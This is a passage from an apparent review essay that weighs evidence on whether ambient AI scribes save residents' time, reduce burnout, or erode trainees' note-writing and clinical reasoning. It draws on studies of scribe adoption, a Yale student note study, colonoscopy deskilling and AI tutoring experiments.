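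Some of this drop might have happened anyway. Suppose a resident asks for a scribe in a month when her patients are unusually complicated and she is behind on her notes. The next few months will probably be easier, so her documentation time will fall even without the scribe. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Subtracting the other residents' change doesn't remove it, because they didn't start from a bad month. The confidence interval doesn't account for it either. The problem would be smaller if the 37 had been slow for a long time, but the institutions had to supply only six weeks of data from before adoption.

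It is also possible that the scribe really helped these residents a great deal, because they had the most time to save. Even then, the figure would be a poor guide to what an average resident would gain.

The saving in total EHR time is also in doubt because it depends on statistical adjustment. After adjustment, resident adopters saved 113.9 minutes. Before adjustment, their total time fell by 1.71 hours, slightly less than the 1.92-hour drop among residents who never had a scribe. Adjustment also reverses the comparison for EHR time outside scheduled hours.

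Part of the explanation is that the unadjusted "after" period begins when an institution's first clinician got a scribe, so it includes months when other adopters did not yet have one. But residents also get faster as they train. The adjusted model removes changes over time across the whole sample, but about three quarters of the sample were attendings, whose total EHR time fell by only 0.27 hours without a scribe. Unless the model also adjusted for residents' own progress, its estimate of the scribe's effect would include some of that progress. This is less of a concern for documentation time, which hardly changed among residents without a scribe.

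Rotenstein and colleagues caution that few residents used scribes, and they call for dedicated research on residents' time and learning. Their overall findings were similar when they left residents out. Raka and colleagues are more confident and call the benefit "likely replicable", reasoning that trainees have the heaviest documentation burden. The two smaller studies offer limited support for this, since neither found a saving as large as five to ten minutes per patient.

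### Less effort, with or without less time

Wright and colleagues compared trainees' EHR records from the two-month Yale pilot with those from the previous six months. The trainees spent about as long on each note as before, but their average score on the NASA Task Load Index fell by 13 points. This questionnaire asks people to rate how demanding a task was, how rushed they felt, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they were.

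The trainees seem to have found their notes easier to write, but not to have finished them sooner. They may have typed less and spent the time they saved checking the draft. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool or an easier month.

Teachers need to know which part of the work got easier. A resident will report a lower task load if she no longer has to type or hunt for headings, but also if she accepts "asthma" as the assessment without considering other diagnoses. The questionnaire can't distinguish between the two, and only the first is clearly good for her training.

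The Florida residents finished their notes faster with the scribe. Anderson and Koran-Scholl compared January to March 2025, before the residents had the scribe, with April to June, when they did. Documentation time fell from about 11 minutes per patient to about 8 and stayed there. The total time residents spent in each patient's record also fell, from 39 minutes in March to 29 in April, but it was back to about 40 in May and June. The number of times they switched between tabs also fell and then rose again. Residents may have spent the time they saved on other work in the record, such as reading old notes, but the pilot didn't track this.

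All 15 residents were in the last year of a three-year residency. Some of their extra speed could have come from experience, and some of the improvement in their well-being from being close to graduation. The pilot had no control group, so it could not separate these effects from the scribe's.

In *Ambient AI in Residency Training*, a letter responding to the pilot, Rehman (2026) says the scribe saved residents more than two hours per week. The pilot reports no weekly figure, and at three minutes saved per patient, a resident would have to see about 40 patients a week to save that much. Rehman's sounder main point is that the pilot evaluated efficiency and not competence, so it can't show how prolonged use would affect residents' documentation skills. Neither the Florida nor the Yale pilot was designed to test those skills, although a separate Yale study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on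 Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*, looked at medical students' notes.

### Stronger evidence from practicing physicians

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, each physician had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. Random assignment helped keep the slowest or most enthusiastic doctors from being concentrated in the groups with a scribe.

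Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% CI 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, which was not a significant difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so these averages include many notes written without one. Doctors who used a scribe for every visit might save more time.

The DAX group still reported a lighter workload, with task load falling about 40 points on a 400-point scale relative to the control group. This resembles the Yale result and makes self-selection a less likely explanation for it. However, the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which can affect survey answers, and the survey results were reported as secondary findings that need confirmation. A second randomized trial, summarized in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic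 Trial*, found 0.36 fewer hours of documentation per day (about 22 minutes) and lower work exhaustion.

Earlier studies had suggested much larger effects. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 23 of them in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. Documentation burden fell by 0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies and documentation time by 0.72 across 17, which are moderate effects by convention. The 16-minute saving in the five health systems is only about 0.15 standard deviations.

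The quality of the 23 studies probably explains some of this gap. None was a randomized trial, and 11 compared clinicians before and after they got the software. Half of the studies had 40 participants or fewer. The results for time varied greatly, and their pattern suggested that small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The review also included studies of other tools, such as ChatGPT for discharge summaries or replies to patients' messages. Few of the 23 studies involved trainees.

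Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, set stricter entry rules and required studies to use validated questionnaires. Only two studies of ambient scribes contributed to their estimate for documentation time. The estimate was a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ranged from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Their results for mental workload were more favorable but also came from very few studies.

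Gong and colleagues suggest that scribes could replace the burden of writing with a "verification burden", the effort of supervising the software. None of the studies they reviewed had measured this burden with a validated instrument. Some of it would be desirable for a trainee. If a resident's task load falls because she has stopped checking her drafts, both she and the patient are worse off.

### Where the saved time goes

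In Singapore, Tan and colleagues timed documentation as well as eye contact. Clinicians with the scribe spent 4.5 minutes per consultation on documentation, down from 5.3. But the total time per patient, including preparation and work after the visit, barely changed. The clinicians seem to have spent the saved time with their patients. They worked in outpatient clinics and were already used to the scribe, so a resident with many unfinished ward tasks might use the time differently.

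The junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* expected to spend the time a scribe saved them on patients. One said a complex discharge summary could take more than half an hour, and that there might be three or four patients to discharge in a day. The doctors had used a scribe only in a simulated ward round, so this was a prediction. A discharge summary also covers an entire hospital stay, so a scribe that had recorded one conversation could draft only part of it.

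Rotenstein and colleagues measured only one use of time, which was seeing more patients. After adjustment, adopters overall had 0.49 more visits per week than they otherwise would have. Residents had 2.56 more (95% CI 1.56 to 3.56), a large increase for people who had been seeing about nine patients a week. None of the five institutions required clinicians to see extra patients in return for a scribe. But the residents' figure comes from the same 37 volunteers, and programs often book more patients for residents as they advance, so the scribe may not account for all of the increase.

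If the increase is real, it could help residents learn. Residents need practice with many kinds of patients, and 2.56 extra visits a week would add up to more than a hundred a year. But the estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption, and nobody knows whether the increase lasts. Residents would also write less about each patient. A resident might see three people with heart failure instead of two, without working through the evidence for any of them. Whether she would learn more depends on what she does between visits, and extra patients leave less time for that.

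Residents could also use the time they save for sleep, reading or teaching. Rotenstein and colleagues didn't assess how clinicians reallocated their time, although they suggest that some of it went to reviewing records, answering messages and following up test results. The Florida pilot didn't record how residents used the time they saved. The claim that scribes give residents more time to study is therefore a guess, even where the time saved on notes is well measured.

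A busy clinic will tend to fill free minutes with patients or messages, so a program that wants residents to study or rest would have to protect the time that scribes save. It could also use some of that time for education, for example by having residents write their own assessment before they see the scribe's draft.

### Burnout and learning

Family medicine residents in the later years of training spend more than three hours a day in the EHR after normal working hours, according to a study that Anderson and Koran-Scholl cite. A resident who gets some of that time back might sleep more, read about a patient's disease, or have enough energy to ask her attending a question. By this argument, a scribe could improve learning indirectly even if it took away some useful practice.

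The argument first requires that scribes reduce burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) reports the most encouraging results. After 30 days with a scribe, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group, and the analysis covered 263 of the 451 people who enrolled. Those who disliked the software may have been less likely to complete the second survey. Participants had been in practice for 15 years on average, and 88% were attendings.

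The evidence on burnout is less clear. Harvey and colleagues (2026) found that a scribe reduced clinicians' note-writing time and their EHR time outside working hours, but did not significantly change their symptoms of burnout. Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe. The participants in all three studies were volunteers who adopted the software early, and the researchers calculated that the effect in a new setting could range from a very large benefit to substantial harm.

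If burnout does fall, time savings are probably only part of the reason. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-system study, said in a statement from Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the lower burnout in earlier studies. Doctors may also feel better because they can look at the patient, or because they no longer have to remember the whole conversation until they can write it down. Looking at the patient could help trainees learn. It is less certain that they would benefit from having less to remember, since remembering the conversation is also how they notice that a fever doesn't fit with migraine.

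Evidence on trainees' well-being is thin. In Florida, 13 residents completed a short well-being questionnaire before and after using the scribe. Their total scores and their scores for work pace and EHR stress improved significantly, but their ratings of workplace support did not. In *Trainee Well-Being in the Digital Age*, Terry and Gonzalez (2026) surveyed 74 trainees at a rural teaching hospital about AI use in general. Those who used AI more reported less burnout but more distress. A single survey can't show whether AI caused either, and distressed trainees may turn to AI more often.

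Even if scribes were proven to reduce burnout, that wouldn't show whether residents learn more. The experiments on structured reflection showed that effort and learning don't always rise and fall together, so a resident's relief at the end of a shift is a poor guide to what she will be able to do unaided the following year.

Ekstrom examined six prominent evaluations of scribes in practice and found that none reported long-term effects on thinking or education. Ekstrom proposes multisite studies of trainees in programs with and without scribes. These studies would also need to record residents' exhaustion, sleep and study time to find out whether less burnout leads to more learning.

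## What has been measured in trainees' notes

Only one published study appears to have tested how a scribe's draft affects the notes trainees write. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), first-year students at Yale wrote a note, and some of them then saw a scribe's version of the same visit and could revise their own.

The students wrote their notes as part of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which they see actors playing patients at timed stations. In May 2025, all 104 students in the class took a full history and did a physical examination at two 45-minute stations. They then had 48 hours to write a note about the second patient. They had to submit a note to pass, but its quality didn't affect their result. By then they had watched a nine-minute video on note writing, read a short handout and received feedback from instructors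 on at least two earlier notes.

The researchers used the scribe only after the exam, when they ran the audio recordings through Abridge to produce an AI note for each visit. Forty-seven students volunteered for the second stage in return for a $25 meal voucher. Each student got the AI note only after submitting their own, and had another 48 hours to write a "hybrid" note that drew on both.

Eight fourth-year students scored the notes after a 75-minute training session. The same rater scored both of a student's notes and was not told that they were a pair or that AI had been involved in one of them. This blinding may have been imperfect, because raters knew the students' names and could have guessed that one of two notes by the same student about the same patient was a revision.

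### What QNOTE rewards

The raters used QNOTE, which divides a note into 12 elements, such as the chief complaint, the medications and the assessment. Each element has one to four components, which the rater judges fully acceptable (100 points), partially acceptable (50), or unacceptable or missing (0). The element's score is the average of its components. The Yale raters left out the problem list and the follow-up information, which the course materials didn't explicitly cover.

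In *QNOTE*, Burke, Hoang and colleagues (2014) tested the instrument on 300 notes about 100 outpatients with type 2 diabetes. Agreement among the 16 practicing physicians who rated the notes was 0.82, close to the figure for R-IDEA. But raters can agree on criteria that have little to do with reasoning. According to *Comparing audiovisual visit and in-person visit note quality*, a rater scoring the assessment considers whether the writer put the problems in order of importance, gave enough information, and was clear and concise.

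Suppose the student who saw the baker had written "Most likely asthma, then smoking-related lung disease." A generous QNOTE rater might give this full marks because it is clear, concise and ranked. Under R-IDEA, it would earn two points for the ranked differential and none for explaining it, because it cites no findings. Habboush and colleagues, who have used QNOTE with residents, warn that a trainee can complete every section of a note without showing the thinking behind the assessment and plan.

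The scores are another reason for caution. The clinic notes that Burke and colleagues collected averaged 65, while the Yale volunteers' own notes averaged about 85 across the ten elements. First-year students are unlikely to reason better than the clinicians who wrote the clinic notes. The students had two days to write up one patient, and different people scored the two sets of notes.

### Scores before and after the AI note

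These are the average scores for the 47 volunteers:

| QNOTE element | Student's own note | Hybrid note | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 69.1 | 59.6 | 0.05 |
| History of present illness | 87.5 | 87.8 | 0.86 |
| Past medical history | 88.6 | 87.5 | 0.34 |
| Medications | 91.1 | 88.7 | 0.67 |
| Adverse drug reactions | 90.8 | 86.5 | 0.17 |
| Social and family history | 92.3 | 90.4 | 0.14 |
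| Review of systems (routine questions about other symptoms) | 79.4 | 77.3 | 0.80 |
| Physical findings | 92.2 | 88.7 | 0.29 |
| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 | 0.97 |
| Plan of care | 81.9 | 76.6 | 0.26 |

The assessment, which matters most for clinical reasoning, hardly changed. The chief complaint changed most, with the number of students who had a fully acceptable one falling from 21 to 16 and the number who had an unacceptable one rising from 3 to 7.

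Talwalkar and colleagues looked at the AI notes afterwards for an explanation. Raters gave full credit for the chief complaint only if it included how long the patient had had the symptom, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes included the duration there. A student who had written "breathlessness for three months" might have seen "breathlessness" in the AI note and shortened her own to match. The researchers regard this as a reminder of automation bias. The students could also have made a choice of style, since a student may reasonably leave the duration to the history that follows. Scores for the history didn't fall, so the notes as a whole probably didn't lose much information about timing.

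The drop could also be due to chance. The researchers tested ten elements without adjusting for the number of tests. If the AI notes had no effect on any element and the tests were independent, at least one test would still have about a 40% chance of reaching p = 0.05. The missing durations make a real effect more plausible, but the researchers looked for them only after seeing the scores.

Talwalkar and colleagues conclude that the AI notes had little impact on quality. That is fair for any single element of the notes, but average scores fell for nine of the ten elements. Together, the averages dropped from 85.2 to 82.2, and the chief complaint accounts for only about a third of the drop. The researchers plotted students' overall scores but did not test the difference, and scores for elements of the same note tend to rise and fall together. The results are therefore consistent with no effect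 or a small loss of quality, and don't suggest that the typical student's note improved.

### Weaker and stronger students

The effect seemed to depend on how good the student's own note was. Of the 12 students with the lowest-scoring notes, 9 improved, while 8 of the 12 with the highest-scoring notes got worse. Scores dropped by at least 20 points for 5 of the 47 students.

Regression to the mean could make scribes appear to help weak students and harm strong ones, because a low score partly reflects bad luck, such as a rushed evening or a rater who missed a line. The scale's upper limit could also contribute, since a student who scored 98 could gain at most 2 points but lose far more. Talwalkar and colleagues give both explanations, but add that the pattern could still be real, because economists have found that generative AI improves the work of low performers and may worsen the work of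 high performers.

The researchers can't separate the effect of the AI note from the effect of having two more days and a reason to reread. A third group of students who revised their notes without an AI note could have helped by showing how much scores change on a second attempt.

### What the students thought

The 47 volunteers also answered a short anonymous survey. The shares who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement were as follows:

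| Statement about the AI note | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Its useful content was similar to that of my own note | 39 (83%) |
| It was more concise than mine | 37 (79%) |
| It would help as a first draft before I write my own | 31 (66%) |
| It left out important details | 26 (55%) |
| Regular use may reduce my ability to learn to write a good note | 10 (21%) |

Talwalkar and colleagues take the results as a sign that students were discerning about the AI notes' omissions. However, these students could compare the AI notes with their own finished notes, and a trainee who starts from an AI draft wouldn't have that comparison. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether the students who noticed omissions wrote better hybrid notes.

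Two thirds of the students thought the AI note would help as a first draft. Most clinicians use a scribe this way, but the study deliberately did not. Only a fifth of the students worried about their learning. Each had seen just one AI note, so these opinions are first impressions.

### What the study leaves open

Talwalkar and colleagues report "no detriment to clinical reasoning" among students who mostly wrote good notes on their own. The study was a weak test of this because students saw the AI note only after they had chosen the facts, summarized the problem and ranked the diagnoses, which left little reasoning for the scribe to take over. The researchers acknowledge that writing first may have protected the students, but they couldn't measure how much because no group saw the AI note first.

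The volunteers may also have been stronger than their classmates. Their own notes scored higher on average than those of the 57 other students on nine of the ten elements, including the assessment (79.3 against 73.2). None of these differences was statistically significant, but less confident writers might have relied more on the AI notes than the volunteers did.

The students' own notes, which the researchers call "human-only", may have been written with AI help. Students could use any resources they liked, and the paper doesn't rule out chatbots. If some students used one, the study compared notes with different amounts of AI help.

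The researchers didn't score the AI notes because earlier studies had found such notes to be of high quality. Newer evidence is less favorable. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* describes a Veterans Health Administration comparison in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on five recorded primary care cases. Raters who didn't know the source scored the human notes higher in all five. The gap was widest for a case of acute back pain, where people averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. Without scores for the AI notes at Yale, we can't tell whether the students did well to keep their hybrid notes nearly as good as their originals despite poor AI notes, or failed to benefit from excellent ones.

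The most important gap is that the researchers didn't test the students again. A hybrid note shows what a student can produce with an AI note beside her own. To find out whether she learned anything, or missed learning something, they would have had to test her on a new patient without an AI note.

### Studies since then

No later study appears to have compared trainees' notes or reasoning with and without a scribe. Four months after the Yale study came out, Raka and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate or whether their reasoning suffers when they stop writing notes themselves. They mention a pilot in which 48 internal medicine residents used a scribe for nearly 1,000 notes over six months, but describe it as a report of residents' and faculty members' opinions.

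Other recent studies are related to this subject but do not address it. Hu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, compared two groups of 25 medical interns in China, one of which received AI feedback in addition to their teachers' comments. The interns wrote the records themselves, so the study concerns AI feedback rather than AI-written notes. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a survey that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of rotations in which they used AI to help read scans and make diagnoses. The students rated their own critical thinking, which is a poor substitute for testing it. Still, the survey suggests that researchers can follow several hundred trainees for a year.

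### A study that could answer the question

Ekstrom proposes recruiting trainees as they enter programs that have recently adopted scribes, along with trainees in similar programs that are delaying adoption. Researchers would test everyone on standardized cases at entry, halfway through training and at the end. Each time, trainees would write notes and work through diagnostic problems both with AI and without it. Ekstrom calls the unaided tests "AI-off probes". The researchers would follow trainees to graduation and, where possible, into their first years of practice.

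Invented scores out of ten show why the study needs both the comparison programs and the unaided tests:

| | Entry, without AI | End of training, with AI | End of training, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with scribes | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Programs that delayed | 4 | 8 | 7 |

At the end of training, the two groups perform equally well with AI. The residents who trained with scribes lose two points when the software is switched off, but this alone doesn't show harm, since useful software ought to raise scores. Their unaided score of 6 is worrying because residents who trained without scribes score 7. Both groups started at 4, so the gap opened during training. This would be evidence of never-skilling, even though the residents with scribes had improved.

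Ekstrom also suggests a smaller version for programs that can't manage the full study. A program would score its trainees' notes on one or two standardized cases at the same three points, always with AI available. This would produce only the middle column for one group. The program could see excellent notes at the end of training and not know whether its residents could write them without AI. Adding one unaided case at each point would take little extra work and make the results far more informative.

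One or two cases are also too few, because success with one problem predicts little about success with another. Cases can differ greatly in difficulty, as they did for the fourth-year students in Taiwan. Residents given an easy case at entry and a hard one at the end would seem to have learned nothing, but if they were given the same case each time, they might remember the answer.

Ekstrom recommends the PDQI-9, which rates a note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organization and succinctness (*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*). Only one of the nine, whether the note is "synthesized", comes close to clinical reasoning, so Ekstrom pairs the PDQI-9 with separate tests of diagnosis. Researchers could also score the notes' assessments with R-IDEA, which would show whether trainees had argued against alternative diagnoses.

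Ekstrom lists other results that would point to harm, but these would be harder to interpret. One is that trainees write worse notes on standardized cases than earlier cohorts did. Few programs will have kept such notes from before scribes. *Artificial intelligence based assessment of clinical reasoning documentation* offers a large baseline of real admission notes, but residents' current notes may contain a scribe's text, so comparing the two would partly measure the software. Another result is that the heaviest scribe users reason worst at the end of training. In the study of five health systems, residents who got scribes had spent more time on documentation before they got them. If slow writers also tend to be weaker at reasoning, heavy use could accompany poor reasoning without causing it.

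### Practical obstacles

Comparison programs without scribes may be the hardest to find. Most US hospitals on Epic already had an ambient tool by mid-2025, and those still without one may have held back because they care more about teaching. Researchers can match programs by size and specialty, but not easily by how much their attendings teach. Rehman and others also want residents to show they can document well before they use a scribe. If programs adopt that rule, residents with scribes will already be better at writing notes, and a comparison within one program will make the software look more helpful than it is.

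Residents in a program without scribes may have used one as students, or may use a chatbot to think through cases. Researchers would have to record this use, which trainees might not report honestly. The researchers would also need many programs, because residents in the same program share teachers and patients. As a result, 200 residents from two programs provide much less evidence about scribes than 200 residents from twenty.

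Ekstrom admits that following trainees for five to seven years is unrealistic for many programs. A family medicine resident who enrolled in the summer of 2027 would finish in 2030. By then, vendors would have replaced the scribe she started with, perhaps several times. The study's results would describe the effects of training with a series of products, some of them obsolete.

The unaided tests also need care. A resident who hasn't typed a full note for two years may be slow at it, and a time limit could stop her before she reaches the alternative diagnoses, in which case her score would reflect her typing. Letting everyone dictate, or allowing plenty of time, would reduce this problem. Residents may also make little effort on a test that doesn't count.

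Random assignment would deal with some of these obstacles. Shafazand suggests several kinds of trial. In a parallel-group trial, some trainees get a scribe and others don't. In a stepped-wedge trial, every program eventually gets one, in random order, which may persuade more programs to take part. Researchers would then have to compare residents in the same year of training, because residents improve with time anyway. In a crossover trial, each trainee works with the scribe for one period and without it for another. This works well for measuring workload but badly for measuring learning, since a trainee who has learned to weigh diagnoses in the first period still knows how in the second.

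A shorter experiment, proposed by Talwalkar and colleagues, could begin sooner. It would randomly assign students to see the AI note before or after writing their own, and score several of each student's notes beforehand so that one unrepresentative score can't distort the result. Raka and colleagues would run such studies in simulation centers, where every trainee can see the same patient and researchers can plant the same errors in every draft. Testing everyone unaided on new cases a few weeks later could show whether starting from a draft leaves students less able to reason alone. In the structured reflection experiments, the benefit appeared only after a week, so a same-day test could easily miss the effect.

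## Skill loss and learning in other uses of automation

Until researchers follow trainees who learned with AI scribes, critics and supporters have to argue by analogy. Critics can cite doctors who looked for bowel polyps with AI and students who practiced mathematics with a chatbot. Supporters can cite the human scribes that teaching hospitals employed before the software existed. Some of these cases resemble note-writing much more than others.

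### Experienced doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and marks suspicious tissue on the screen. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

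Four Polish centers introduced AI detection software in late 2021, after which the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the endoscopist used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

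The drop may have causes other than deskilling. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose skill within three months, and suggested that they may only have changed their habits. Osmani also noted that the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies after introducing AI, including those that used it, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Allan Tucker of Brunel University mentioned major changes to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study.

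The patients also differed, with women making up 62% of them before the change and 55% after it. This probably doesn't explain the drop, because men are more likely to have adenomas, so a larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. Zhou is more concerned about differences that the researchers couldn't adjust for, and about how patients came to be in the group without AI after the change. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors who hurry will find fewer adenomas.

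The result is harder to interpret because detection in the colonoscopies with AI was also below the earlier rate without it. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the rate with AI as 25.3%. If the software helped and nothing else had changed, the doctors should have done at least as well with it as they used to do alone. They may have become less careful in general, even when using the software, or the workload or mix of patients may have lowered detection in both groups.

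In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the result as "skill reallocation". They suggested that endoscopists with AI may spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe as long as hospitals audit doctors' performance without AI and schedule practice without it. In a letter published alongside, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on, and inferred that doctors were waiting for its marks instead of searching. Budzyń and colleagues answered that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses.

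Either account could apply to a resident with a scribe, who may watch the patient more closely or rely on the draft to include the important details.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested the same doctors before, during and after a period with detection software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recruited six endoscopists who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven who had performed between 100 and 1,000. Over the whole trial, the 13 doctors performed 5,013. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

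| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their odds of finding a polyp, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' results changed little throughout. The Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69 is below the confidence intervals for both groups, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

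Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they performed the unaided colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a real effect might have worn off. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, doesn't fit this explanation. The hospital installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide some loss.

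The same problem matters more for trainees. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase of the Norwegian trial came an average of 17 months after the first. They might have improved in that time without AI, though in one study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates leveled off after about 300 colonoscopies. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't rule out never-skilling. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

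*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the AI software was available. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on such software, which would hide their lack of skill until the software was removed. The study measured performance with the software available, so it can't show whether this happened.

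### Practicing with an AI tutor

The best-known evidence about beginners comes from an experiment at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students were in grades 9 to 11 and had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

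One group of students practiced with only their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem on request. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of solutions. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

During practice, students using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues found that these students had tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". Students who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook group, despite their much higher practice grades. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that failing to detect a deficit suggests, but doesn't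 prove, that GPT Tutor's hints prevented one.

A scribe would be like GPT Base if its draft gave the baker's diagnosis as asthma, and like GPT Tutor if it instead asked the student when the baker's wheezing gets better.

Later experiments found similar effects in adults. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomized study of 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The developers already knew how to program, so they resembled a resident who reasons well about pneumonia but has rarely seen lupus.

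In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get a solution by typing "answer?", but then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, this group performed worse and was less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout. However, people who suddenly lose a tool may be annoyed or need time to adjust, so an immediate test can make a temporary change look like poor learning.

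In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when the researchers made it easier to get. Their later unaided skill was more closely associated with how much independent reasoning they had kept doing than with how often they had asked for help. A trainee receives a scribe's draft without having to ask. By this account, her learning depends on whether she still reasons about the patient once she has the draft.

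Not all experiments found harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions one in which AI improved people's performance while they had it, but researchers detected neither skill loss nor learning afterwards. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor helped university students prepare for an exam. The 334 students used the tutor to study a textbook rather than to complete an assignment for them.

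### The Stanford review

Walker, Fesler and colleagues tried to make sense of these conflicting results in a review that Stanford published in November 2026. They had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June and found 52 with strong causal evidence, 42 of which examined AI tools for students. They concluded that AI seems to be better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use consistently helps.

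Clinical notes are written work, so studies of writing are especially relevant to scribes. In one study, Contractor and Reyes asked 211 US undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an analytical essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic, immediately afterward and a week later. When they wrote without AI, their style and clarity were better than the other group's, but the overall quality was not. Students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better ones while they had it, but lost this advantage when they wrote without it. Gains lasted better among students who had mainly asked AI for explanations.

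The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic. Still, the experiment is closer to note-writing than the mathematics experiments are, because students had to select and organize information. The result is also milder, since students who had AI drafts lost an advantage but didn't clearly do worse than students who had never used AI.

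In a study in Brazil, undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts in it. Residents who save time on notes could have the same problem.

A study of 199 US college students complicates the lesson from Turkey. Those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. This fits the finding that students learned about as much from an expert's completed reflection table as from filling in their own. Software that gives trainees the answer may therefore do little harm if it also explains the answer well, but the baker's draft doesn't do that.

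Walker and colleagues found some learning gains that lasted three days to a week, but no evidence on whether they last longer. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found only marginal gains on a delayed test when students had to answer three problems in a row correctly before moving on. Most of the papers in the Stanford review were preprints, and many of the students were undergraduates studying science or programming.

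### Medical students and language models

Language models can greatly improve the diagnoses that medical students make while using them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which 68 students each diagnosed three written cases of diseases affecting the joints and immune system. Students who had ChatGPT and traditional resources ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who had only traditional resources. The students with ChatGPT did better than the model by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

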